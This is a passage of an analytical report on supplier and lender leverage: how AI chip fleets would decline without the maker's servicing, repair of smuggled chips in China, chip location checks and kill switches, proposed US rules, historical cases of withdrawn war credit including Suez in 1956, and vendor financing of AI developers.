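AI chips lose capacity more gradually than military aircraft when their maker stops servicing them. Owners can run chips until they fail, because a failure kills nobody, and a large data centre has thousands of identical chips to share the work. Withdrawing servicing would probably take a year or more to do serious damage, whereas the Afghan air force lost half of its working Black Hawk helicopters in about a month. A cut-off could work much faster if chips needed their maker's permission to run.

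Withholding maintenance first harms whoever owns the chips. A developer that rents compute relies on its cloud provider for repairs, but the provider can do far more harm by closing the developer's account than by failing to fix a broken part.

### What a data centre needs after delivery

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions while Meta trained a language model on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes 78% of them to hardware. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 23%, and devices attached through PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, caused 18%. Faulty GPU processors caused 7%, network switches and cables 5%, and solid-state drives 4%. Cooling failures caused only two interruptions.

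An owner can buy many of these parts from several companies, but not the most important ones.

| What the owner needs | Who can provide it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement GPUs, including their memory | The chip's designer; workshops can repair some old ones | The owner has fewer working chips |
| Special links between the GPUs in a rack | Mostly the chip's designer | Chips in the rack may be unable to work together |
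| Ordinary network cables and switches | Several makers | Jobs stop or slow down until someone replaces the part |
| Drives, fans, pumps and power supplies | Many makers | The affected server or rack stops |
| Firmware and drivers | The chip's designer | Installed versions keep working, but bugs remain |
| Licensed software | Its publisher | The right to use it may end on a fixed date |

High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot swap it like memory in a desktop computer. If it fails, the owner usually replaces the whole GPU. Nvidia normally replaces defective GPUs under a three-year warranty, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

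Firmware is the basic software that runs inside a device, and drivers let the rest of the computer use the device. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed cryptographically, so an outside company cannot write a replacement. A working chip keeps running without updates, but its owner may have a fault that only Nvidia can fix. Some storage drives in Meta's cluster had a firmware bug that locked them in read-only mode. Meta could have bought another company's drives, but a customer with a similar bug in its GPUs would have had to wait for Nvidia to fix it or switch to different chips.

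Owners also need to identify which part has failed, and large owners can learn to do this without the maker. Meta built a tool that monitors how GPUs exchange data to find the one delaying the others. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Chips that silently produce wrong numbers are harder to find. In Meta's job, they caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. A smaller company without such engineers would depend more on Nvidia's technicians.

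### Interruptions and lost chips

Most published reliability figures count interruptions to a training job rather than permanent chip failures. The GPUs in a training job wait for one another at every step, so one faulty chip or cable can stop thousands of them. The job then restarts from its last saved copy, sometimes on the same hardware.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates jobs that can resume on the same chips from those whose chips first need a reset, repair or replacement. For example, a memory error may end the program running on a GPU but leave the GPU able to run another. Restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. These results differ too much to provide a standard ratio for estimating the number of dead chips from the number of interruptions.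 Many of the remaining failures may also need only a reset, which uses no spare parts.

The best-known record comes from 2024, when Meta described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At eight GPUs to a server, that is 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3 for Meta's newer job on 32,000 GPUs, about 40% lower. Meta achieved this partly by fixing particular faults and partly by quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs, which is practical only if the owner has others to replace them.

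Larger clusters fail more often. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that something failed every 18 minutes. Size alone does not explain this, because scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give a failure about every 50 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of the 18 minutes and left only 44% of the time for training. Meta's engineers then split the job into groups, so that when one group failed, the others could keep training while it recovered. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80% without more reliable chips.

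Estimates for networks vary even more. *MCCL* (2026), a paper about the software GPUs use to exchange data, cites a calculation for a cluster with 100,000 GPUs. If each link to a network switch lasted five years on average, the first failure would come in less than half an hour. But according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba measured a much lower failure rate, 0.057% of such links a month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours. Some parts also slow down without failing, which can delay a whole job and is harder to detect than a failure.

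IBM's figure for hardware failures in its AI clusters, 2% to 5% a month, is the most relevant to supplier leverage. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which cites this figure, adds that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to servers and none were repaired, between 54% and 78% of the servers would still work after a year. That is a much faster decline than for individual chips, because a fault in any part can make a server fail.

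Owners also stop using machines that are not broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster over 55 days, notes that operators exclude servers because of confirmed faults, slow performance or caution. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese language model, reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and that engineers kept them out of large training jobs. An owner who could not get replacements would probably put such machines back to work and accept more interruptions.

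### How fast an unserviced fleet would shrink

The Llama 3 job gives a rough upper estimate of how many chips an owner might lose. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a different GPU, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its GPUs in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. The true figure was probably lower, since some of those GPUs would have worked again after a reset. The same calculation for Meta's newer job gives about 3% a year, or 5% if every faulty PCIe device is counted as a lost GPU.

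If an owner loses a fraction f of its chips each year and replaces none, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t.

If 9% of chips fail each year, 91% remain after one year, about 75% after three and 62% after five. This assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which may be too optimistic. People in China's chip trade told reporters that failures had become more common among GPUs that had run around the clock for years.

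How the owner can use the surviving chips depends on how tightly the equipment links them. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and one of Nvidia's newer racks links 72. If chips fail independently at 9% a year, very few of these racks will still have all 72 chips working after a year.

| Share still available, at 9% losses a year | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 91% | 75% |
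| Eight-chip servers with no failed chip | 47% | 10% |
| Eight-chip servers, after moving good chips into the gaps | 91% | 75% |
| 72-chip racks with no failed chip | 0.1% | practically none |

The second row shows how much cannibalisation helps. An owner of 1,000 servers would have only about 470 complete ones after a year, but could assemble 910 by taking good chips from the rest. This works better than stripping aircraft because each dismantled server provides up to seven good chips, the part that the other servers need most. It requires technicians who can move the chips without damaging them.

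An owner can also keep using a server after some of its GPUs fail, but less efficiently. *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on running language models after hardware failures, describes how hard it is to divide memory and computation evenly among seven GPUs instead of eight. Racks, too, need to be able to run with failed chips. A rack that could work with any 64 of its 72 chips would have about an 80% chance of still being usable after a year without repairs. After three years the chance would be below 1%, because about 18 chips would have failed.

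Spare chips delay the decline. An owner who starts with one spare for every ten chips in use could replace all its losses for about a year. Its fleet would then shrink, and after three years it would have about 83% of its original working capacity, instead of 75% without spares. Meta already keeps a few GPUs on standby so that a job can restart quickly, but a reserve for a year-long cut-off would have to be far larger. It would also be expensive, because stored chips earn nothing and become outdated.

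With enough spares and skilled technicians, a developer could keep operating without the supplier's servicing for a year or two, long enough to look for another supplier. Losing new deliveries would probably hurt it sooner, because it would fall behind its competitors. Withdrawing servicing is therefore a weak threat against an owner of ordinary servers, though it is stronger if the owner's work depends on intact racks.

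### Repairing banned chips in China

The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100, two of Nvidia's main AI chips, to China in 2022, but smugglers brought in large numbers. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace these chips there, so owners have turned to independent workshops. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies offered such repairs.

One company in Shenzhen had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, and it had a room with space for 256 servers where it could test the chips under realistic conditions. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. A second company said it could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. The workshops test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and replace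 broken parts.

At a loss rate of 9% a year, 500 repairs a month would be enough to maintain a fleet of about 67,000 chips. That is an upper limit, since the company may not always have worked at full capacity and some repaired chips may soon have failed again. But it suggests that a few small workshops can offset much of the decline shown in the table. Repairs are also cheap compared with buying new chips, and owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to try them. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* points out that these owners have no warranty and can get only limited numbers of replacements.

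Nvidia says that only it and its authorised partners can provide the service customers need, and that using restricted products without that service makes no technical or economic sense. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this claim, and the demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese owners disagree. The workshops' figures also come from people advertising a business. Nobody has published how often their repairs succeed or how much computing time owners lose while they wait.

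Independent workshops can replace parts on a circuit board, but they cannot make new Nvidia processors, so they depend on broken GPUs for parts. They also cannot write signed firmware. Newer equipment may be harder to repair, because faults in a 72-chip rack can involve its cooling and internal links as well as the chips. Even so, the lack of support has not deterred buyers. Traders said in 2025 that demand was moving to the newer B200, even though an eight-GPU server cost over 3 million yuan.

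Contact with the maker can also expose a smuggled machine. In November 2026 reporters entered the serial number of a rack in a Shanghai data centre into a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. They had found the number in regulatory filings about a bank loan secured on the rack. The database identified the Taiwanese manufacturer and the model, which holds 72 advanced Nvidia chips and is illegal to ship to China without an American licence. An owner who wants official repairs must reveal even more, so the maker can find out where its products have gone.

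### Why chipmaking machines depend more on their makers

A chip factory has far fewer machines than a data centre has GPUs, and every wafer must pass through the lithography machines many times, so losing one lithography machine can hold up the whole production line. These machines have moving parts that need precise adjustment, and their makers station engineers at customers' factories to keep them working. A local workshop would find it much harder to take over this maintenance than to repair circuit boards.

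In October 2018, the US government accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory maker, of using designs stolen from Micron and barred American companies from supplying Jinhua. American equipment makers recalled the engineers who were helping to set up its new factory, and its plans for mass production stalled.

The United States applied similar pressure more widely in October 2022, when new rules required American citizens and green-card holders to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Americans who worked for Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had to leave their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. American equipment companies also withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese memory-chip maker. But YMTC already had a working factory and its own experienced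 engineers, and it kept producing. Losing foreign engineers seems to do most harm while a factory is still being set up, although two companies are too few to prove it.

ASML continued to service most of its machines in China. In 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could maintain all of them, but could not use American parts on a small number of advanced ones. The Netherlands has had its own controls on some machines since 2023 and prefers to decide on licences case by case.

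American lawmakers proposed stricter limits in April 2026 with the MATCH Act. The original version of the bill would have ended maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's restricted machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 of the machines it targets are thought to be running there. These machines use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than the one in ASML's most advanced machines, but Chinese factories use them to make Huawei's AI chips.

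It is uncertain how much damage a ban would do. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall after 12 to 18 months, but names no source for this estimate. Critics of the bill argue that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. With more than 300 machines, they could also strip some for parts. A ban might therefore help China learn to make its own equipment, much as the American embargo encouraged Turkey to develop its arms industry.

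A servicing ban would also be expensive for ASML, whose finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could reduce revenue by 14% to 15%. On 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, that would be nearly €5 billion. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so his figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines, which customers would not buy without the promise of maintenance.

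The bill has since become milder. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 4 December 2026) reported that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. If it becomes law, its effect will depend on how many permissions Washington grants. A permission requirement could give Washington more leverage than a ban, because it could make repairs conditional on a factory's cooperation.

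### Location checks and expiring licences

Instead of waiting for equipment to wear out, a maker could build controls into the chips. The mildest is a location check. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that no other chip can produce. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the chip's secret signing key.

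A location check tells the maker or a government that a chip has moved or stopped responding, but it does not stop the chip from working. Someone must then decide what to do. The maker could refuse to sell the owner more chips or to repair the ones the owner already has.

With an expiring licence, the maker would send each chip a signed permission to run until a certain date or for a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature and stop, or slow down, when the permission ran out. If licences lasted three months, a maker that refused to renew them could halt a customer's entire fleet within that time, whereas normal failures at 9% a year would stop only about 2% of it. Spare chips would not help, because they would need licences too. The customer would have to break the protection or find another supplier.

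A remote off switch, or kill switch, would be faster still, because the maker could send a command that disabled chips immediately. Both features would make a threat to cut off a customer much more powerful and would take the maker little effort to use. They would also give customers, even those who had no quarrel with the maker, a strong reason to buy from somebody else.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, denies that the company's GPUs contain any of these features and opposes adding them. It argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single weakness to attack, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption scheme with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

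Nvidia had a commercial reason to raise this security objection. China's regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). But the objection does not depend on Nvidia's motives. Anyone who stole the key to an off switch could shut down many data centres at once. Expiring licences have a similar weakness, because an attack on the renewal system could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

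### What Congress would require

American lawmakers have moved towards checking where chips are rather than disabling them. A 2025 proposal would have required both location checks and restrictions on chips starting up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach a less demanding measure, the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way to detect whether exported AI chips have illegally reached countries such as China.

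Under a version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the department would have a year to issue its rules. Exporters might satisfy them with data centre inspections, regular statements from a trusted American company or location checks by timed messages. The department could set different rules for different regions and customers. It could also require companies to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm.

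The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, limits on where chips can run, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Its rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American developer would encounter them only in its foreign data centres. Stronger controls could come later, because the amendment tells the department to study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips and lets it require improvements it judges appropriate.

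The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for an earlier version of the bill, projected that the government would need about ten more employees, at $12 million over six years. With so few people to track a worldwide trade in chips, the government would rely on Nvidia and other exporters to do most of the checking.

### What Nvidia already ships

Nvidia already has a tool for this kind of monitoring, called Fleet Intelligence. Owners install a small program on their servers, and it sends Nvidia's cloud service information about the chips' temperature, power use, faults and software. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, the company said that using it was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking. The program can read data from a GPU but cannot change its settings.

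By May 2026 the tool was available free to all owners of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The GPU signs a description of its state, and a service run by Nvidia compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The older H100 does not support this check.

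On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when American officials inspect them. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

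| Feature | In Nvidia products in December 2026? | Required by Huizenga's version of the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a chip and its firmware are genuine | Yes, on the two newest generations | Not specifically |
| Location check | Yes, through software that the owner installs | Yes, or an alternative such as inspections |
| Expiring licence for the chip | None announced | No |
| Remote off switch | No, according to Nvidia | No |

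Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for these customers in less than a year, without any change to the chips they had already bought. Nvidia could require it because the customers want more of its chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced penalties for refusing. However, a refusal to supply the next order would be enough to worry most cloud providers.

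The check for genuine firmware could also let Nvidia disable GPUs indirectly. If a cloud provider set its systems to reject any GPU that hadn't recently passed the check, Nvidia could put those GPUs out of use by failing them or closing the checking service. A provider could avoid this risk by treating a failed check only as a warning and letting its staff decide whether to keep the GPU running.

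## Withdrawing credit: lenders and governments at war

A lender can put pressure on a borrower by declining to lend again, which usually breaks no contract. Governments at war are especially vulnerable because they spend far more than they collect and cannot easily stop. Yet of three well-documented cases in which lenders cut off their credit, only Britain's retreat from Suez in 1956 shows a lender quickly getting a government to change its policy.

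### How lenders gain and lose power

A borrower is most exposed when its loans fall due soon, when few others will lend to it and when it cannot postpone its spending. Suppose a government has C in cash, spends E a month, collects R a month in taxes and owes D, which falls due evenly over m months. If nobody lends it anything new, its cash lasts for

C / (E − R + D/m) months.

Suppose a government has $100 million in cash, a monthly deficit of $20 million and debts of $600 million. If the debts fall due over five years, it must repay $10 million a month, and its cash will last just over three months. If they fall due over six months, it must repay $100 million a month, and its cash will last about 25 days. If other lenders replaced four-fifths of the six-month loans as they fell due, the cash would last two and a half months. Cutting the deficit would also help, but a government at war has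 to feed and pay its soldiers every month.

A large debt can also give the borrower power over the lender. Suppose a single lender is owed the whole $600 million and would recover 40% of it if the government failed. Refusing to lend more would leave the lender with $240 million. If it lends another $50 million, it gets back $650 million if the government survives and $260 million if it fails. Ignoring interest, the new loan is worth making if it gives the government at least an 8% chance of survival. A new lender would refuse the same deal because it has no earlier loans to recover. The existing lender's threat to stop lending is therefore hard to believe. A supplier that has guaranteed its customers' debts, as Nvidia has, faces a similar problem.

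### Philip II and the Genoese bankers, 1575–77

Philip II of Spain was at war in every year of his reign, which began in 1556, and 60% of his spending went to his forces. Silver from the Americas provided 40% of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, reconstructed his borrowing from 438 loan contracts. Genoese bankers provided about two-thirds of his short-term loans. They also controlled the sale of his long-term bonds, so he could not easily avoid them by issuing bonds instead.

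The king broke off the arrangement first, suspending payments in September 1575 on 12.3 million ducats of debt, 1.9 times his annual revenue. The Genoese then stopped lending to him and stopped moving his money to Flanders, where his army was fighting Dutch rebels. In 1576 Spanish soldiers there mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which badly weakened Spain's position in the Low Countries.

The economist James Conklin argued in 1998 that the bankers had caused the mutiny by cutting off the army's money, and that this forced Philip to settle with them. Drelichman and Voth reject this account. They found that German and Spanish bankers moved 2.1 million ducats to Flanders during the two-year suspension, and that the Crown itself carried about 400,000 more. The total was about 1.25 million a year, compared with 1.1 million a year in the previous four years. In August 1576 Philip owed the mutineers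 123,000 écus (gold coins). He had sent 400,000 since May, including 300,000 earmarked for them.

Drelichman and Voth blame a collapse of authority instead. The Spanish governor died in March 1576 and Dutch nobles seized control of the ruling council, so Philip had money in Flanders but no loyal officials to carry out his orders. Mutinies were also common there, with 32 during Philip's reign.

The four-year average makes the king's position look slightly better than it was. Transfers had been rising quickly and reached 1.6 million ducats in 1575. Including the coins the Crown carried, the army got about 1.3 million in 1576, a fifth less. That may have hurt, but it was far from the complete stop that Conklin's explanation requires.

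The bankers' refusal to make new loans was more effective. Economists have argued that such a boycott should collapse, because a new lender could profit by serving a king abandoned by his old ones. The Fugger, a German banking family, considered lending to Philip, and their agent in Spain suggested a loan to pay the troops. But in September 1576 Hans Fugger warned his brother that the Spaniards would drain them of money and then stop paying them too. He was right to worry, because Philip needed more than the Fugger could provide. He would eventually have to make peace with the Genoese, and could then default on the Fugger.

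The Genoese could also punish a partner who made a separate deal with the Crown. They lent in overlapping groups and held collateral for each other's loans, which they could seize from that partner. Two leading bankers, Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo, negotiated with the Crown on their own in 1576 but reached no agreement.

Philip settled with the bankers in 1577. He agreed to repay 62% of the debt on average, in long-term bonds backed by new taxes, and they lent him another 4.2 million ducats. The bankers gave up claims worth about 4.7 million ducats to restore a business that had been profitable. Drelichman and Voth credit the boycott with getting the king to settle, but higher revenue also made the settlement possible. Sales taxes brought in 3.2 million ducats in 1576, up from 1.1 million the year before, and silver imports had risen sharply by 1577.

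### Britain and American loans, 1916–17

During the First World War, Britain bought huge quantities of supplies from the United States, which was neutral until April 1917, and helped pay for its allies' purchases. To get dollars, it shipped gold, sold American shares and bonds, and borrowed, largely through the New York bank J.P. Morgan. The Federal Reserve Board (1917), which supervised the new American central banking system, estimated that Americans had bought about $2 billion of foreign securities between the start of the war and the end of 1916.

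In an October 1916 memo quoted by Mental Floss, the British finance minister, Reginald McKenna, warned the cabinet that by the following June the American president would be able to "dictate his own terms to us".

Britain and France were then planning to sell short-term government bills in New York. On 28 November 1916 the Board warned American banks that these were unsuitable as permanent investments and not truly short-term. It also told private investors to check carefully that foreign securities were sound. By 1 December the two governments had told Morgan not to issue the bills, according to a news cable in Papers Past's *Loans from America*. On 4 December McKenna told the House of Commons that they had done so because of the Board's attitude (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1916).

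The warning closed off a source of credit within three days, but the Board had not asked Britain to do anything. The Board said it was concerned that American banks were tying up too much money in securities. The banks' holdings of securities other than US government bonds had grown from 124% of their capital and reserves in June 1914 to 150% two years later. President Woodrow Wilson, however, was trying to get Britain and its enemies to attend a peace conference.

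British leaders disagreed about whether they could resist Wilson. *Plotting for Peace* (Larsen, 2021) describes one group that thought the war effort would fail without the Americans and came to favour a peace arranged by Wilson. A rival group insisted Britain was safe from American pressure. Larsen thinks the first group was right about Britain's financial dependence on the United States, and that Wilson came closer to holding a peace conference than other historians have recognised. But the conference never met, and Britain kept fighting.

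Britain's position worsened over the winter. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram of 5 March 1917, Walter Hines Page reported that Britain could not keep up its American purchases without shipping more gold. It needed most of its gold to support its paper money, and German submarines had made shipping the rest too dangerous. A few days later the governor of the Bank of England told Page he did not know how Britain would pay for supplies it had already ordered.

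Page also warned that a collapse in Allied orders would cause a panic in the United States. The lender was at risk too, because American exporters had come to depend on customers who could pay only with American credit. Page wanted Washington to help the Allies, so he had reason to stress the danger. On 8 March the Board softened its position. According to the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1917), it now said that banks could usefully put a reasonable amount of money into foreign securities, citing the needs of American foreign trade and the country's growing gold reserves.

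Germany then sank American ships, which brought the United States into the war in April 1917 and solved Britain's immediate problem. Congress set aside $3 billion for loans to the Allies, according to *War borrowing*, an account of American war finance. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had worked at the British Treasury during the war, recalled in *Cancellation* (1928) that when the Americans joined, Britain could still just about finance itself but could no longer finance its allies.

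American entry into the war gave Britain much more money but made it depend on a single lender, the US government. Britain dropped other plans for raising dollars so that they would not compete with Liberty bonds, the US government's war bonds, according to a British note in the State Department's records. In late June ministers told Page that Washington had advanced only half of what they needed that month. Their agents in the United States had only enough money to support the pound for one more day.

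In July the two governments quarrelled over $400 million that Britain owed Morgan. British officials told Page that the American Treasury had promised to cover the debt, but the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, denied this. On 2 August Britain admitted that it was supporting the pound only with dollars from the American government, as the State Department's *The British Embassy to the Department of State* (1917) records.

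Britain now depended on American credit more than it had in November 1916, and the United States could have ruined Britain's finances almost overnight. But doing so would have wrecked the American war effort against Germany, so a threat to cut Britain off completely would have been less credible than before. Washington could still bargain over the size and timing of its loans, as the disputes that summer showed.

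### Suez, 1956

Britain's weak point in 1956 was its currency. Foreign banks, companies and governments held large amounts of pounds and could sell them at any time. The Bank of England had promised to keep the pound at $2.80, so when holders sold pounds, it had to buy them with dollars from its reserves. Pounds held abroad therefore worked rather like loans that the lenders could call in without notice.

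Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank tried to keep its reserves above $2 billion because it expected markets to treat anything lower as a sign that Britain might have to devalue. Britain had a surplus on its trade and other current dealings with the rest of the world throughout 1956 and 1957, so it was not living beyond its means. The danger was that people would sell pounds because they expected others to do so.

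Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a plan agreed with Britain and France, which began their own attack two days later. The United States opposed the invasion, and on 2 November the United Nations General Assembly approved a US resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. The United States also refused to support the pound or let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member countries short of foreign currency. On 6 November the British cabinet accepted a ceasefire.

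The cabinet made that decision on false information. Harold Macmillan, then finance minister, told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) of its reserves in a week. The historian Kunz (1990) found that it had lost $85 million. Time's *Worse to Come* gives the loss for the whole of November as $279 million, almost exactly Macmillan's figure for the week. Macmillan also said that the American central bank was helping to drive down the pound, but Kunz found that this was untrue. His claim that Washington would block an IMF loan was accurate.

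Kunz believes that Macmillan deliberately misled the cabinet because he wanted a ceasefire. The evidence is indirect, since officials gave him the correct weekly figure only on 7 November, the day after the meeting. But Kunz doubts an experienced finance minister would have made that mistake on such an important question. Either way, the fear of losing reserves influenced the ceasefire more than the actual losses did.

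Ministers had other reasons to stop. Most of the world had condemned the invasion, the Soviet Union was making threats, and the prime minister, Anthony Eden, was ill. Eden wrote in his memoirs that the run on the pound was more dangerous than the Soviet threats. Kunz agreed that money mattered but noted that historians were still divided over why the cabinet gave way. Boughton attributed the ceasefire to financial and diplomatic pressure together.

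Money played a clearer part in the withdrawal. Macmillan had expected American help once the fighting stopped, but Washington insisted that the troops leave Egypt as well. Britain had lost $200 million by 16 November, and traders in New York sold pounds heavily on 20 and 21 November. On 22 November Macmillan appealed to the American Treasury secretary, George Humphrey. In a telegram published in *Suez and the United States*, he warned that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists.

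Macmillan was in effect arguing that the lender would suffer too if the borrower failed. Humphrey replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". He could risk waiting because Britain could meet the American demand before the pound collapsed, and the United States could then rescue the currency.

On 4 December Macmillan would have to announce that Britain's reserves had fallen below $2 billion, and without support he expected to have to abandon the $2.80 rate. The government set itself a deadline of 22 December for withdrawing its troops and announced on 3 December that they would leave. The same day Humphrey, who had previously warned against borrowing more than $561 million from the IMF, proposed that Britain take that amount at once and arrange to draw another $739 million if needed.

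American opposition had been a bigger obstacle to a loan for Britain than the IMF's own rules. The rules prohibited loans to cover a large and sustained outflow of money, which was essentially Britain's problem, but the IMF's board approved the full $1.3 billion within days, with only Egypt abstaining.

Boughton calls Britain's need for money the perfect lever for forcing an immediate withdrawal, and the timing supports that judgement. But France and Israel also withdrew soon afterwards, without facing runs on their currencies. Diplomatic pressure therefore mattered too, and France would have found it hard to stay without Britain. The financial crisis probably explains the speed of Britain's withdrawal better than it explains why the whole operation failed.

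### How fast credit worked

| Case | What the lender wanted | Could the borrower do it at once? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip II, 1575–77 | Repayment | No, the debt was nearly two years' revenue | A settlement after about two years, with large losses for the lenders |
| Britain, 1916–17 | The Board asked for nothing; Wilson wanted peace talks | No, other governments also had to agree | Britain cancelled its bills within days but fought on |
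| Suez, 1956 | A ceasefire and withdrawal | Yes | A ceasefire within a week and an agreement to withdraw within five |

Withholding credit from Britain during the Suez crisis worked within weeks, whereas shortages of spare parts took months or years to weaken the air forces of Turkey and Iran and changed neither government's main policy. Britain gave in with about $1.9 billion still in its reserves. A currency can fail long before the reserves run out if enough people expect it to, while an air force can keep flying until it runs out of parts.

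The other two cases show that a lender can act quickly without getting quick results. The Genoese stopped lending immediately, but Philip held out for two years because other bankers still moved his money and his tax revenue rose. The Federal Reserve Board disrupted Britain's borrowing in three days, but Britain still had gold and other ways to borrow, and was still fighting when the United States joined the war four months later. These resources gave both borrowers time, much as stockpiles and smugglers helped Iran keep its aircraft flying.

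All three cases fit the idea that withdrawing credit works best when the demand is clear and the borrower can meet it at once. The British cabinet could order its troops out of Egypt in a single meeting. Philip could not find 12.3 million ducats, and Britain could not make peace in 1916 without its allies and Germany. But Britain also had less at stake at Suez. It could leave Egypt and remain secure, whereas many of its leaders in 1916 thought a compromise with Germany would be a disaster. They might have refused even if Wilson had made a clear demand and threatened to stop all lending.

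## Financing AI developers: investments, guarantees and debt secured on chips

AI developers depend on continued lending, and chip suppliers increasingly back the loans. In vendor financing, a supplier gives a customer money or credit to buy the supplier's products. The simplest form is deferred payment. Nvidia (2026) says in its quarterly report of August 2026 that customers usually pay soon after delivery, but that some with strong credit ratings may take between 90 days and a year. Most AI developers have no such rating, so suppliers help them by buying their shares, guaranteeing their rent or supporting loans secured on chips.

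A signed deal usually binds the supplier, so its leverage lies mainly in the money the developer will need next.

### What a guarantee is worth

Lenders charge risky borrowers more. In September 2025, interest rates on data centres closely linked to loss-making start-ups such as OpenAI had reached 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for projects backed by companies like Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia is Backstopping America’s AI Boom*. A borrower that repays a loan of P in equal yearly payments over n years, at an interest rate of r, pays

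P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) a year.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $10 billion over 5 years | Yearly payment on $10 billion over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.37 billion | $0.87 billion |
| 9% | $2.57 billion | $1.10 billion |
| 15% | $2.98 billion | $1.60 billion |

Chips become outdated quickly, so loans to buy them have to be short. On a five-year loan, paying 15% interest instead of 6% to 9% raises the yearly payment by 16% to 26%. On a 20-year loan for a building and its power supply, the same difference raises it by 46% to 83%. A guarantee from a financially strong company lowers the interest rate, so it saves proportionally most on the parts of a data centre that last longest. Nvidia, for example, could borrow for 20 years at about 5.6% in June 2026.

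Some projects would not go ahead at any interest rate without a guarantee. The landlord of a planned OpenAI data centre in Ohio agreed to the lease only if Nvidia guaranteed it. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* reports that Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, said in November 2026 that many smaller cloud providers would lose access to capital if Nvidia stopped providing guarantees. Apollo benefits from the guarantees because it arranges loans that they back, but Nvidia also says that smaller cloud providers and AI developers cannot yet borrow enough on their own.

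### Shares bought in instalments

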